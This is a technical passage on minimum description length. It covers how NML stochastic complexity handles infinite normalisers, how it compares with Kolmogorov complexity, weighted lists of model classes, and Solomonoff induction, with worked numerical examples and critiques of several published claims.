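The simplest remedy is to allow only means between −B and B, which gives a finite normaliser of 1 + 2B · √(n/2π). The choice of B can then change which model is selected, even when both bounds are far from the data. For example, take 25 measurements whose average lies four standard errors from zero. With B = 10, COMP is 5.4 bits and the class with an unknown mean gives the shorter code. With B = 1,000, COMP is 12.0 bits and a mean of zero gives the shorter code.

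If the range is too narrow, the average can fall outside it, which makes the code longer. With B at 10 and an average of 12, the code is about 72 bits longer than it would be for an equally good fit with the average inside the range. Luosto describes the opposite problem in clustering, where the bounds can be too wide. Each cluster adds a constant to the code length that depends on the bounds, so for any data set there are bounds wide enough to make a single cluster the best solution.

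Sometimes the experiment provides a limit. An investigator counting trials until the first success may decide beforehand to stop after a certain number. If the standard deviation is also unknown, the density grows without limit as the fitted standard deviation shrinks to zero, but the precision of the measurements sets a lower bound on it. Without such information, the investigator has to invent the bounds.

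One can also include the bounds in the code. A meta-two-part code first specifies a range and then uses NML within it, but the investigator must decide how to divide the parameter values into ranges. Renormalised maximum likelihood treats the bounds as further parameters and normalises again. Luosto reports that this method does not work well for all problems.

### Luckiness functions

A luckiness function lets the regret rise gradually instead of setting a sharp limit. With the weights w introduced above, the regret is log C_w − log w(θ̂(x)), where C_w is the sum or integral of P̂ · w over all data sets. The only requirement is that C_w is finite and positive. (Suzuki and colleagues print the code length without the term −log w. That is harmless only where the weight is 1. If every weight were 1/2, the resulting "probabilities" would add up to 2.)

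For a normal mean, C_w is √(n/2π) times the area under w. The table below gives the regret for 25 measurements, relative to the class with no limit on the mean. The bell-shaped weight is exp(−μ²/200), and the long-tailed weight is 1/(1 + μ²/100).

| Observed average | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means limited to −10 to 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | about 146,000 | about 17.7 million |
| Bell-shaped weight | 5.6 | 6.4 | 77.8 | about 7,200 |
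| Long-tailed weight | 6.0 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 19.3 |

The long-tailed weight makes the code about half a bit longer near zero but far shorter if the guess about the scale is wrong. Luosto recommends codes of this general kind. The regret of his code is constant as long as the estimated mean lies in a chosen interval and the estimated spread is not too small. Outside the interval, the regret grows very slowly with the distance from zero.

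The investigator must now choose where the code should be short and how fast the regret may grow elsewhere. This choice can still determine which model is selected. In the test problem, with the bell-shaped weight, the model with an unknown mean has the shorter code by 5.9 bits. Making the weight a hundred times wider raises the regret to 12.3 bits, and the model with a mean of zero again has the shorter code.

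As with the two coin tosses above, a luckiness function and a Bayesian prior can produce the same code. For these 25 measurements, a mixture over normal means with a bell-shaped prior of standard deviation 10 gives exactly the same code lengths as luckiness NML with a bell-shaped weight of width 10.002. The calculations still differ, because a prior weights every member of the class and averages their likelihoods, whereas a luckiness function weights only the member that fits best.

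Whether a prior is uniform depends on the scale used for the parameter, whereas a luckiness function that gives every coin a weight of 1 does so on any scale. For large samples and smooth classes, a constant luckiness function corresponds to Jeffreys' prior rather than a uniform one.

The difference in meaning between a prior and a luckiness function matters most when interpreting the result. A Bayesian who centres a prior on zero believes the mean is probably near zero, and after seeing the data can state the probability that it is positive. Someone who centres a luckiness function on zero only wants short codes there, and can't get such a probability from it. One could even base the weights on the length of a program that computes each distribution.

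In another version of luckiness NML, the weight also affects the fit, because the code uses the θ that maximises w(θ) times the likelihood. A weight that peaks at zero pulls the estimate towards zero. Luosto regards this as a departure from the original aim, because the regret is no longer measured against the best fit in the class.

### Setting aside start-up data

The remaining remedy is to treat some of the data, here the first measurement, as known and normalise only over the possible continuations. For the normal class with unknown mean, the integral of the maximised density over x₂, …, xₙ is √(n/2π), whatever the value of x₁. With two measurements, the code's predictive distribution for x₂ is normal with mean x₁ and variance 2. Sequential NML also needs some initial data to be treated as known, because its first normaliser is infinite.

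Setting observations aside removes the need for a bound or weight, but the investigator has to choose which ones. In the test problem, suppose we set aside a measurement of 0. To compare the classes fairly, we also leave it out of the code for a mean of zero. The class with an unknown mean then gives a code 9.2 bits shorter. If we set aside a measurement of 3 instead, the advantage shrinks to 2.7 bits, because we have removed strong evidence against a mean of zero from the comparison. Measurements that arrive in time order have a natural first one to set aside, but the choice is arbitrary for a sample of patients in no particular order.

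Richer classes need more start-up data. If the standard deviation is also unknown, one measurement is not enough, and even two fail if they are equal. A comparison must set aside the same observations for every class, so the class that needs the most start-up data determines how many are set aside. This loss hardly matters with thousands of measurements, but it could be half the data when there are only four.

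## How far stochastic complexity agrees with Kolmogorov complexity

Many authors call stochastic complexity a computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. Let SC(x) be the stochastic complexity of a binary sequence x of length n relative to a class M, and let K(x) be its Kolmogorov complexity. If M is computable, SC(x) can fall below K(x) by only a limited number of bits, whatever the data. There is no such limit on how far SC(x) can exceed K(x), and the excess can be thousands of bits for a very regular sequence. Such a large excess is rare, however, if the data come from a distribution in M.

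### An upper bound for every sequence

Call a class computable if some program can calculate the maximised likelihood of any sequence to any desired accuracy. For such a class,

K(x) ≤ SC(x) + K(M, n) + c.

Here K(M, n) is the length of the shortest program that describes both M and n, and c depends only on the universal machine.

To prove this, we write a program that prints x, made up of fixed instructions, the description of M and n, and the codeword of x under the NML distribution. The machine calculates the maximised likelihoods of all 2^n sequences and divides each by their sum. It then builds a prefix code from these probabilities by marking off intervals, as in the proof of the Kraft inequality, and prints the sequence that matches the codeword. The codeword has SC(x) bits, apart from rounding. At finite accuracy the machine can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so it adds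 a very small amount to each probability and halves the result, which adds one bit to the codeword. The program would take far too long to run on 10,000 digits, but K depends only on its length.

For Grünwald's disorderly sequence with 2,000 ones, SC(x) is about 7,226 bits relative to the coin-tossing class. Grünwald and Vitányi give a self-delimiting code that describes a number n in about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, which is about 22 bits for 10,000. The Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is therefore at most 7,248 bits plus the length of a program that describes coin tossing and carries out the steps above, which is the same for every sequence.

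The bound needs the term for describing M. Suppose someone looks at the 10,000 fair-coin tosses and then defines a class whose only member gives those tosses probability 1. Relative to this class, the stochastic complexity is zero, although K is almost certainly close to 10,000. Marx and Vreeken (2018) omit this term in *Causal Discovery by Telling Apart Parents and Children* when they write that stochastic complexity is never below K(x). The omission matters little if the class is simple and the sequence is long, but if someone has tailored the class to the data, it leaves out the bits needed to describe that class.

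The same argument works for any single computable distribution in place of NML. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, use a version for distributions over infinite sequences, which they credit to Marcus Hutter. If ν is such a distribution, then

K_m(x) ≤ K(ν) − log ν(x) + c,

where K_m(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The program may go on printing, so it does not have to describe n. The mixture of coins with Jeffreys' prior satisfies this bound directly. NML does not, because its forecasts change with the horizon.

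### A lower bound for typical data

For the other direction, let K(x | M, n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x given M and n. These programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the values 2^(−K(x | M, n)) add up to at most 1 over all x.

Now draw x from the NML distribution and pick a margin of c bits. If K(x | M, n) is more than c bits below SC(x), then

P_NML(x) = 2^(−SC(x)) < 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(x | M, n)).

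Adding this up over all sequences with such a shortfall gives a total probability below 2^(−c). Barron and colleagues used this argument to limit how often a rival code can beat the code of the true distribution. The argument does not require the rival code to be computable, so the rival can be the shortest program itself. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the result for data from any computable distribution P by comparing P with the universal distribution m, where m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. If x comes from P, then m(x) is at most k times P(x) with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

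The NML distribution is only a coding device, and real data do not come from it. Suppose they come from some member of M, such as a coin with a particular θ. That member gives x a probability no greater than the maximised likelihood of x, which is 2^COMP times the NML probability of x. Any event is therefore at most 2^COMP times as probable under that member as under NML. The probability that K(x | M, n) is more than COMP + c bits below SC(x) is then less than 2^(−c). For 10,000 coin tosses, COMP is about 7 bits, so the chance of a shortfall of more than 27 bits is below one in a million, whatever the coin's bias.

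The extra COMP bits in this bound sometimes reflect an actual gap between the two complexities. If θ is exactly 1/5, a program can specify that fraction and use the matching code, which saves an amount over NML that grows like ½ log n. For most values of θ, specifying the value accurately enough takes about as many bits as the matching code saves.

Together, the two bounds imply that on data from a member of a simple, smooth class, K(x) and SC(x) very probably differ by a constant that depends on the universal machine plus a term that grows like log n, while K(x) and SC(x) themselves usually grow in proportion to n. Grünwald and Vitányi give a corresponding theorem about averages. If data come from a computable distribution P, the average of K(x) is at least the entropy of P and exceeds it by at most K(P) plus a constant. The entropy of the NML distribution is the average stochastic complexity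 under that distribution, so if the data come from NML, the average difference between K(x) and SC(x) is at most the number of bits needed to describe M and n, plus a constant.

Bloem, Mota and colleagues (2014), in *A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity*, also restrict the source of the data to a model class. They construct a computable approximation for which the probability of an error above k bits falls exponentially with k. Vitányi notes that they did not derive concrete model classes. Coin tossing is a concrete class for which the bounds above can be calculated, except for the machine-dependent constant.

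*Linear list-approximation for short programs* (2013) reports a theorem of Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin that no computable function can grow without limit and still stay below the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Computing a list of candidate values instead of a single lower bound doesn't help either. If a program's list must always contain the true complexity of an n-digit string, the list's size has to be proportional to n, and a list of all values up to slightly more than n already includes that value.

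For stochastic complexity, we can construct an exception directly. At least one sequence of length n must have a stochastic complexity of n bits or more, since otherwise the NML probabilities would add up to more than 1. A short program can find the first such sequence in alphabetical order by calculating the stochastic complexity of each sequence in turn, so the Kolmogorov complexity of that sequence is at most about log n plus the bits that describe M. For 100 coin tosses, the sequence is 61 zeros followed by 39 ones, which has a stochastic complexity of 100.2 bits despite its obvious pattern.

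### Regular data that the class misses

The digits of π are a less contrived exception. The first 100 binary digits after the point contain 40 ones, so the best-fitting coin gives a code length of 97.1 bits, and the stochastic complexity is 100.8 bits. K may be no smaller for a string this short, because a program that calculates π could take more than 100 bits. As the string gets longer, K grows only like log n, while the stochastic complexity stays close to n bits as long as zeros and ones remain about equally common. Markov chains do not shorten the code either if all short blocks of digits are also about equally common, because the last few digits then do not help predict the next one.

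This does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns the probability of a shortfall. Under the NML distribution, the sequences whose Kolmogorov complexity is overestimated by more than 1,000 bits have a combined probability below 2^(−1000). Coin flips would practically never produce such a sequence, but we encounter the digits of π because people calculate them.

When Vitányi uses an ordinary file compressor in place of the Kolmogorov complexity K, he assumes "natural data". Such data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as π or universal Turing machines, and their regularities are mainly of the kind that a good compressor can find. The compressed length is then not much greater than K. The assumption seems reasonable for many physical measurements. It fails for the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which looks like coin tosses even though a short program and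 a starting value reproduce it exactly.

A different model class sometimes removes the discrepancy. The best-fitting coin for the alternating sequence 0101… with 100 digits is the fair one, which encodes it in 100 bits. Adding 3.7 bits for COMP gives a stochastic complexity of 103.7 bits relative to the coin-tossing class. A first-order Markov chain can predict every digit after the first with certainty. Relative to the class of such chains, the stochastic complexity is about 7 bits, with 1 bit for the first digit and about 6 for COMP.

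As the alternating sequence grows, the first value increases by one bit per digit, but the second, relative to the Markov class, grows only like log n, as K usually does. If the machine is already given n, a program of fixed length can print the sequence, but the stochastic complexity relative to the Markov class still grows. This is because NML spreads its probability over data sets that fit any chain in the class and does not favour the strictly alternating chain, even though that chain has a very short description.

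### Why a richer class can be further from K

Enlarging the model class does not always bring NML stochastic complexity closer to K, although examples like this one suggest that it would. In *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017) write that "the richer the M, the closer we are to Kolmogorov complexity", and Marx and Vreeken make the same claim.

Adding models to a class never worsens the best fit and never lowers COMP, so stochastic complexity falls only if the fit improves by more than COMP rises. Markov chains with no limit on the order are an extreme case, because for every sequence of length n the class includes a chain that gives it probability 1. The normalising sum is then 2^n, and NML gives every sequence the same code length of n bits.

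The same happens with the class of all computable distributions, the natural candidate for the richest class. For any finite sequence x, a simple program that contains x can compute the distribution that gives x probability 1, by returning 1 if its input is x and 0 otherwise. NML for this class therefore compresses nothing, and gives a thousand zeros the same code length as a thousand coin tosses. It is still the minimax solution, since no code can guarantee a smaller regret against a distribution chosen after seeing the data.

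| Class | Best fit to 0101… (bits) | COMP (bits) | Stochastic complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair coin only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All coins | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| Markov chains of order 1 | 1 | about 6 | about 7 |
| All computable distributions | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, at least if we allow only computable parameter values, and this restriction does not affect the figures. The sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is small and the same in every row. As the class grows, stochastic complexity first moves slightly further from K, then much closer, and then almost as far away as before.

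To support their claim, Marx and Vreeken correctly point out that an ideal form of MDL, which considers all programs that print x and halt, is the same as Kolmogorov complexity. But ideal MDL counts the length of each program, while NML adds the same COMP to the code length of every data set, whether the distribution that fits it best is simple or complicated.

The mistaken claim does not affect the calculations in either paper, which use only the multinomial class, the extension of coin tossing to more than two categories. Budhathoki and Vreeken want to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X from paired observations. In theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of the cause's distribution plus that of the effect's distribution given the cause should be no greater, up to a constant, than the total for the opposite direction. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with stochastic complexity and choose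 the direction with the smaller total. On a benchmark of 95 pairs, the method was right for 67%, including all 21 of the pairs with the highest confidence.

These results are weak evidence that stochastic complexity tracks K. Marx and Vreeken define the stochastic complexity of Y given X by using a separate NML code for Y at each value of X. With this definition, the fit terms total n times the entropy of the observed pairs in both directions. Only the COMP terms differ, and they depend on how often each value of X and of Y occurs, not on which values occur together. For example, suppose there are 100 pairs in which X has two equally common values and Y has four. The COMP terms total 20.2 bits for X causing Y and 20.8 bits for the reverse. The method would therefore favour X causing Y, whether Y determines X completely or the two are unrelated. Kolmogorov complexity could differ greatly between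 those cases. A close match with K therefore can't explain the method's successes, though they may still reflect something useful about the number and frequency of values.

### Charging for the length of a program

To get from the class of all computable distributions to K, we need to weight its members. Let P be a computable distribution over finite binary strings, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that calculates P(y) to any accuracy for any string y. Give each P the weight 2^(−K(P)), a luckiness function that favours distributions with short programs. The shortest weighted code for x then has length

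min over P of [K(P) − log P(x)],

and this is equal to K(x) up to a constant.

By the argument for the upper bound, a program can describe x by first describing P and then giving the codeword of x under P, so K(x) is at most K(P) − log P(x) plus a constant, for every P. Conversely, let P be the distribution that gives x probability 1. A program for P needs only a shortest program for x and an instruction to compare the result with the input, so K(P) is at most K(x) plus a constant. The codeword for x under P takes zero bits, so the minimum of K(P) − log P(x) over P is at most K(x) plus a constant.

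The distribution that gives x probability 1 made NML fail for this class, but it causes no problem here because describing it takes as many bits as describing x. For typical coin tosses, this distribution and the fair coin both give a total of about n bits, apart from the bits needed to state n, so memorising the data no longer has an advantage. Grünwald and Vitányi report a similar identity for machines, due to Nikolai Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in which K(x) is the smallest combined length of a machine's description and an input that makes the machine print x.

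A smaller charge would not be enough. Suppose we count only a fraction λ of each program's length, so that the weight is 2^(−λK(P)). Each sequence of n digits has a distribution that gives it probability 1 and whose program is at most about n + 2 log n bits long. Each of the 2^n terms in the weighted normalising sum is then at least 2^(−λ(n + 2 log n)), apart from a constant factor. The logarithm of the sum is therefore at least about

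(1 − λ)n − 2λ log n.

Setting λ = 0 gives the collapse to n bits. With λ = 1/2, normalisation still adds almost n/2 bits to every code length, so even 0101… takes about half as many bits as writing it out. Before normalisation, memorising 10,000 coin tosses would take about 5,000 bits and coding them with the fair coin about 10,000, so a learner would choose to memorise. Li and colleagues find the same threshold, λ = 1, for prediction. If λ is less than 1, a learner who comes within a fixed number of bits of the best score can keep memorising the past, and the total expected error can be infinite. With λ = 1, the weights add up to at most 1, and so does the normalising sum, by the argument that Grünwald and Roos use for two-part codes, so normalisation never lengthens a code.

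This repair makes the code length uncomputable, because K(P), like K(x), is uncomputable. Finding the minimum in some other way would not help. If a program could compute any function that always stayed within a fixed distance of K, subtracting that distance would give a computable lower bound on K that grows without limit, which Zvonkin and Levin's theorem rules out.

### Weighted lists of classes

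A computable compromise is to put the weights on whole classes instead of on all computable distributions. Make a list of computable classes M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and give each a positive weight π(j), with a total of at most 1. To encode the data, first name a class and then use its NML code. Grünwald and Roos take the class that minimises

−log π(j) + SC(x relative to Mⱼ)

as the best explanation of the data. This is a two-part code, but it names only a class, and leaves the choice within the class to NML.

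For Markov chains of order k = 0, 1, 2, ..., we could use the weights 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which add up to 1. Naming order 0 then takes 1 bit, and naming order 3 takes log 20, or about 4.3 bits. The first k digits take one bit each, since too few digits come before them for a chain of order k to predict them.

We also need COMP for each order. By Shtarkov's theorem, no code for a class has a worst-case regret below COMP, so any code whose worst-case regret we can calculate gives an upper limit on COMP. One convenient code adds 1/2 to the counts of ones and zeros in each context. Its regret is greatest when all contexts are equally common and each is always followed by the same digit. The table shows the result for Grünwald's sequence of 2,500 repetitions of 0001.

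| Order | Best fit (bits) | COMP, at most | Naming the order | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,113 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 8,121 |
| 1 | 6,888 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 6,905 |
| 2 | 5,002 | 25.9 | 3.6 | 5,031 |
| 3 | 3 | 47.8 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 4 | 4 | 87.5 | 4.9 | 96 |

Orders above 3 fit no better and have a larger penalty, so order 3 has the shortest code. NML for the union of all these classes would need 10,000 bits for the same sequence. Both codes use the same chains, and their lengths differ only because the first divides the chains into classes and adds the bits needed to name the class.

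A program can find the minimum even though the list is infinite. Encoding the first k digits with a chain of order k takes at least k bits, so once the search has found a total of 55 bits, it can ignore every order above 55. For other lists, the search can stop once naming any remaining class would take more bits than the best total so far. This eventually happens because the weights add up to at most 1.

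The bounds from the beginning of the section also apply here. K(x) is at most the total code length plus the bits that describe the list and n, plus a constant. If the data come from a chain of unknown order k, the probability that K(x | list, n) falls short of the total by more than COMP + c plus the number of bits that name k is less than 2^(−c). For order 3 and 10,000 digits, the chance of a shortfall of more than 73 bits is below one in a million. A single list therefore gives close agreement with K on typical data from chains of every order, as long as the order is small compared with the length of the sequence.

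The claim about richer classes also has a correct version for lists. If we add a new class with a weight of 1/1,024 and reduce all the old weights by that fraction, the code length of any data set rises by at most 0.0015 bits, but it can fall by thousands of bits if the new class fits. For example, the new class could contain a single distribution, which gives the digits of π probability 1. The list would then encode any number of those digits in 10 bits, and the program for π would become part of the description of the list. With unweighted NML, by contrast, a large addition to the class can lengthen the code for every data set that the old class fitted well.

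The weights remain a choice. Li and Vitányi describe a code of Rissanen's that assigns a positive whole number j a length of

log j + log log j + log log log j + … + log 2.865,

where the sum includes only the positive terms. If order k is number k + 1 on the list, this code takes 4.5 bits to name order 3, compared with 4.3 bits under the weights above, and 17.3 bits to name order 999, compared with 19.9. Differences of this size rarely matter for long sequences, but they can decide between two classes when there are only a few dozen observations.

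Some lists of classes have no natural order. Grünwald and Roos consider a regression with m possible explanatory variables, where each subset of the variables defines a class. They first encode the number k of variables in the subset, which takes log(m + 1) bits, and then identify the subset among those of size k. With 20 variables, a subset of three takes 4.4 + 10.2 = 14.6 bits and a subset of ten takes 21.9 bits, whereas equal weights would give each of the 2^20 subsets 20 bits. As with other luckiness functions, the unequal weights are chosen in the hope, rather than the belief, that a few variables will predict well.

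A weighted list still leaves some regular sequences uncompressed, as Grünwald expects of every practical method. As with a single class, a short program can find, for each length n, the first sequence whose total code length is at least n bits. We could add a class for these sequences, but the enlarged list would still leave other regular sequences uncompressed.

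## Comparison with Solomonoff induction

A weighted list of model classes always leaves out some regular sequences that a short program could print. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that covers all of them. It averages over a class that contains every computable probability distribution. For each of these distributions, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the distribution's own by at most a fixed number of bits. No program can produce these forecasts exactly, and researchers have long disputed how useful they are for prediction on a real computer.

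### Probabilities from random programs

Solomonoff's definition uses a machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and never erases what it has written. Computer scientists call such a machine monotone. Feed a universal monotone machine with tosses of a fair coin. Solomonoff's probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

P_Sol(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

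The sum is over the inputs p that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more output, excluding any input that extends a shorter one that already does this. |p| is the number of bits in p. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is P_Sol(x1)/P_Sol(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

The output may stop. For example, a machine might read a single bit and print zeros forever if the bit is 0, or print a single 1 and then keep running without printing anything else if the bit is 1. The sequence 1 has probability 1/2, but 10 and 11 both have probability 0. Under a probability distribution, the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations add up to the probability of the sequence. A semi-measure also allows them to add up to less. Here the missing 1/2 is the probability that the output ends after the 1.

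A modified machine could run some other program after printing the 1, and print a second 1 if that program halts. Anyone who runs this machine can estimate the probability of 11 as 0 until the program halts and 1/2 from then on. A function is semi-computable if some program produces estimates of it that never fall and that converge to the true value, even if nobody can tell how close they are. P_Sol is semi-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe the procedure, which runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x.

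The same function is also a mixture, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains. A universal machine reads a code for some monotone machine i and then imitates that machine on the rest of its input. If the code has 12 bits, random input begins with it with probability 2^(−12), and the bits that follow are again random. Therefore

P_Sol(x) = Σ w(i) · νᵢ(x),

where w(i) is the probability of the code for machine i, and νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i prints x when its input is random. The functions νᵢ are exactly the semi-computable semi-measures, and every computable probability distribution is among them. The equivalence holds in both directions. Each universal machine corresponds to a mixture with positive computable weights, and each such mixture corresponds to a universal machine.

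### A fixed number of bits behind each competitor

Pick any competitor i from the mixture. No term in the sum is negative, so P_Sol(x) is at least w(i) · νᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log P_Sol(x) ≤ −log νᵢ(x) − log w(i).

On every sequence, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than competitor i, where w(i) is the weight it gives that competitor. If the weight is 1/1,024, the predictor never falls more than 10 bits behind, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

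Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π in order. P_Sol gives every prefix of those digits a probability of at least 2^(−1000), so its total loss on them never exceeds 1,000 bits. It can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each such forecast adds at least one bit to the loss. By contrast, NML for coin tossing loses about one bit on every digit.

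This inequality, known as dominance, is what *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* calls the central ingredient in the proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978. Suppose a computable distribution μ generates the data, and let d be the difference between the probabilities that P_Sol and μ give to a 0 in a particular round. A forecaster whose probability is off by d has an expected extra loss of at least 2d²/ln 2 bits in that round. The expected extra loss over all rounds is at most −log of μ's weight, which is K(μ) bits if the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). So the expected values of d², added up over infinitely many rounds, come to at most

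K(μ) · (ln 2)/2.

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this total is about 35, and the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. Leike and Hutter report a similar bound for a learner who guesses the next outcome. If someone who knows μ makes E errors on average, Solomonoff's predictor makes E plus a number that grows no faster than √E.

Li and Vitányi also conclude that the expected squared error in round n shrinks faster than 1/n. This does not follow from the total error being finite, and it is false for a sequence of all ones. A program that prints n ones and then a zero needs little more than a description of n, so after n ones P_Sol still gives a zero a probability of at least about 2^(−K(n)). If n is a large power of two, it has a very short description, and the squared error is much greater than 1/n. The forecasts still converge to certainty,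 but they give a zero more probability when n has a short description.

The convergence theorem requires a computable source, but the regret bound holds for any source. Sterkenburg regards this difference as important. We have no good way to check whether nature is computable, and the statistician Schervish remarked that nature need not share the computational limits of statisticians. But the forecasting methods people can use plausibly have to be computable. The regret bound guarantees that Solomonoff's predictor will do nearly as well as any of these methods, even if none of them does well.

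### How the guarantees differ from NML's

| | Solomonoff's predictor | NML |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Every semi-computable semi-measure | The members of a chosen class |
| Guarantee | Loss at most −log w(i) bits above competitor i | Loss exactly COMP bits above the best member in hindsight |
| Same bound for every competitor? | No, and the bounds have no upper limit | Yes |
| Horizon | Not needed | Usually needed |
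| Computable? | No | Yes, if there are finitely many possible data sets and the maximised likelihoods are computable |
| What someone must choose | A universal machine, or the weights | The class, and also a range, a luckiness function or start-up data if COMP is infinite |

The class of all computable distributions is too wide for a single regret bound to be useful, so the bound has to differ between distributions. Any predictor gives at least one sequence of n binary digits a probability of 2^(−n) or less. Some computable distribution gives that sequence probability 1, so the predictor's regret against that distribution is at least n bits. For the same reason, unweighted NML compresses nothing when its class contains all computable distributions.

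The table may seem contradictory. A coin with θ = 1/5 is one of Solomonoff's competitors, so the regret against it stays below a constant for all n. But by Shtarkov's theorem, no method can keep its worst-case regret for coin tossing below COMP, which grows like ½ log n.

The two statements use different coins for comparison. If the coin with θ = 1/5 has a weight of 2^(−20), Solomonoff's predictor never does more than 20 bits worse than that coin. NML's regret is relative to whichever coin fits the data best. If 2,017 of 10,000 tosses are ones, that coin has θ = 0.2017, and a few more tosses will usually change the fraction. Longer sequences have more possible best coins, and since the weights add up to at most 1, they cannot all stay large. The worst-case bound therefore keeps rising with the length of the sequence.

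Shtarkov's theorem also applies to P_Sol, because the values of P_Sol for all sequences of a given length add up to no more than 1. For 10,000 tosses, its regret against the best coin in hindsight must therefore be at least 6.98 bits on some sequence. The mixture of coins with Jeffreys' prior is a single computable distribution, so it is one of the competitors. Its worst regret at this length is 7.47 bits, so the worst regret of P_Sol is at most 7.47 bits plus the −log weight of that mixture. The worst regret of P_Sol therefore grows with n as NML's does, to within a constant.

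The constant bound is an advantage on some data. If a coin with θ exactly 1/5 produces the sequence, NML's regret passes 20 bits after about 700 billion tosses and keeps growing, while P_Sol's code length stays within 20 bits of that coin's. Rissanen's lower bound on code lengths allows exceptions for coins with a computable θ, because there are only countably many of them.

For short data, stochastic complexity usually guarantees a shorter code length than Solomonoff induction does. Suppose 8 of 40 patients recover. Coding the record with the best-fitting coin takes 28.9 bits, and adding COMP gives a stochastic complexity of about 32 bits, compared with 40 for writing the record out. If describing the mixture of coins takes 100 bits on the chosen universal machine, the upper bound on the code length under P_Sol is about 132 bits. The actual code length may be much shorter, but no program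 can calculate it in general, and it would differ on another machine.

### Putnam's argument and the way around it

In 1963, Hilary Putnam criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that such a rule should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable if it was to count as a method. No rule can meet both requirements, because for any computable rule, always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability produces a computable sequence that the rule fails to predict.

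A mixture of all computable probability distributions, each with positive weight, learns every computable pattern because it dominates each distribution. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do this, so the mixture is not computable. It follows that no program can list all computable distributions and nothing else. If one could, we could choose computable weights and calculate the mixture to any accuracy by adding up enough terms.

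Semi-computable semi-measures were meant to avoid this difficulty, and Sterkenburg compares them with programs that may fail to halt. Suppose a list f₁, f₂, f₃, … contained every computable function that gives an answer for every whole number, and a program could calculate fᵢ(j) for any i and j. Then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list is complete. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever. If g is itself fᵢ for some i, then fᵢ(i) may have no value, in which case g(i) has none either. A program can list all programs, and one universal program can imitate any of them.

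Semi-measures play the same role for forecasting. A monotone machine that stops printing corresponds to a program that gives no answer. A program can list all the monotone machines, and the mixture P_Sol over the resulting semi-measures is itself semi-computable. So P_Sol belongs to the class it dominates, which is impossible for a mixture over all computable distributions.

Approximation from below works for the probabilities of whole sequences, but a forecaster needs the probability of the next outcome. That is a ratio of two such probabilities, and although the estimates of both can only rise, their ratio can fall. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 for P_Sol(x1) and 0.04 for P_Sol(x), so the estimated forecast for a 1 is 0.5. If a slow program then turns out to print x followed by a 0, the second estimate might rise to 0.08, and the forecast would drop to 0.25. Leike and Hutter proved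 in 2015 that the forecasts are not semi-computable, which means that no procedure can avoid such reversals.

Sterkenburg has a short proof that no program can approximate every forecast of the Solomonoff predictor from below. If such a program existed, we could start a sequence with ones and search for a length at which the program's estimate of the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search must succeed, because an endless row of ones is computable and the predictor learns it. We then put a 0, continue with ones until the same search succeeds again, put another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives every 0 in it a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

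The forecasts are still limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to them, though the estimates may move up and down on the way. The same is true if we rescale each round's forecasts to add up to 1, a repair that Solomonoff described. Leike and Hutter show that if we instead remove the programs that print only finitely many digits, the result is not even limit computable for some universal machines.

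Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal. It guarantees an "anytime algorithm", which we can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the algorithm has run long enough, but we do not know how long that is. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster must stop the algorithm at some point. Either a computable rule decides when to stop, which makes the method an ordinary computable predictor subject to Putnam's argument, or no computable rule does, and the method cannot be carried out.

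Widening the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, does not help, because a predictor that dominated them all would not be limit computable. This follows from Putnam's original argument with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program halts. Sterkenburg also questions why anyone who has given up computability should use semi-measures. The mixture over computable probability distributions learns the same computable patterns, and its forecasts are ordinary probabilities. Some researchers interpret the missing probability in a semi-measure as the chance that the world ends, but if that could really happen, one could encode it in the data like any other event.

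### Which universal machine?

Any two versions of P_Sol dominate each other, so their code lengths for the same sequence differ by at most a constant that depends on the two machines. But for any given data, this constant can be large enough to reverse the forecast.

Suppose an ordinary universal machine gives a sequence of 100 ones a probability of 1/32. We can build a second machine that favours a particular sequence, as we did for Kolmogorov complexity. If its input starts with 0, it prints 100 ones followed by zeros forever. If its input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. After 100 ones, the second machine gives a probability of about 0.97 that the next symbol is 0.

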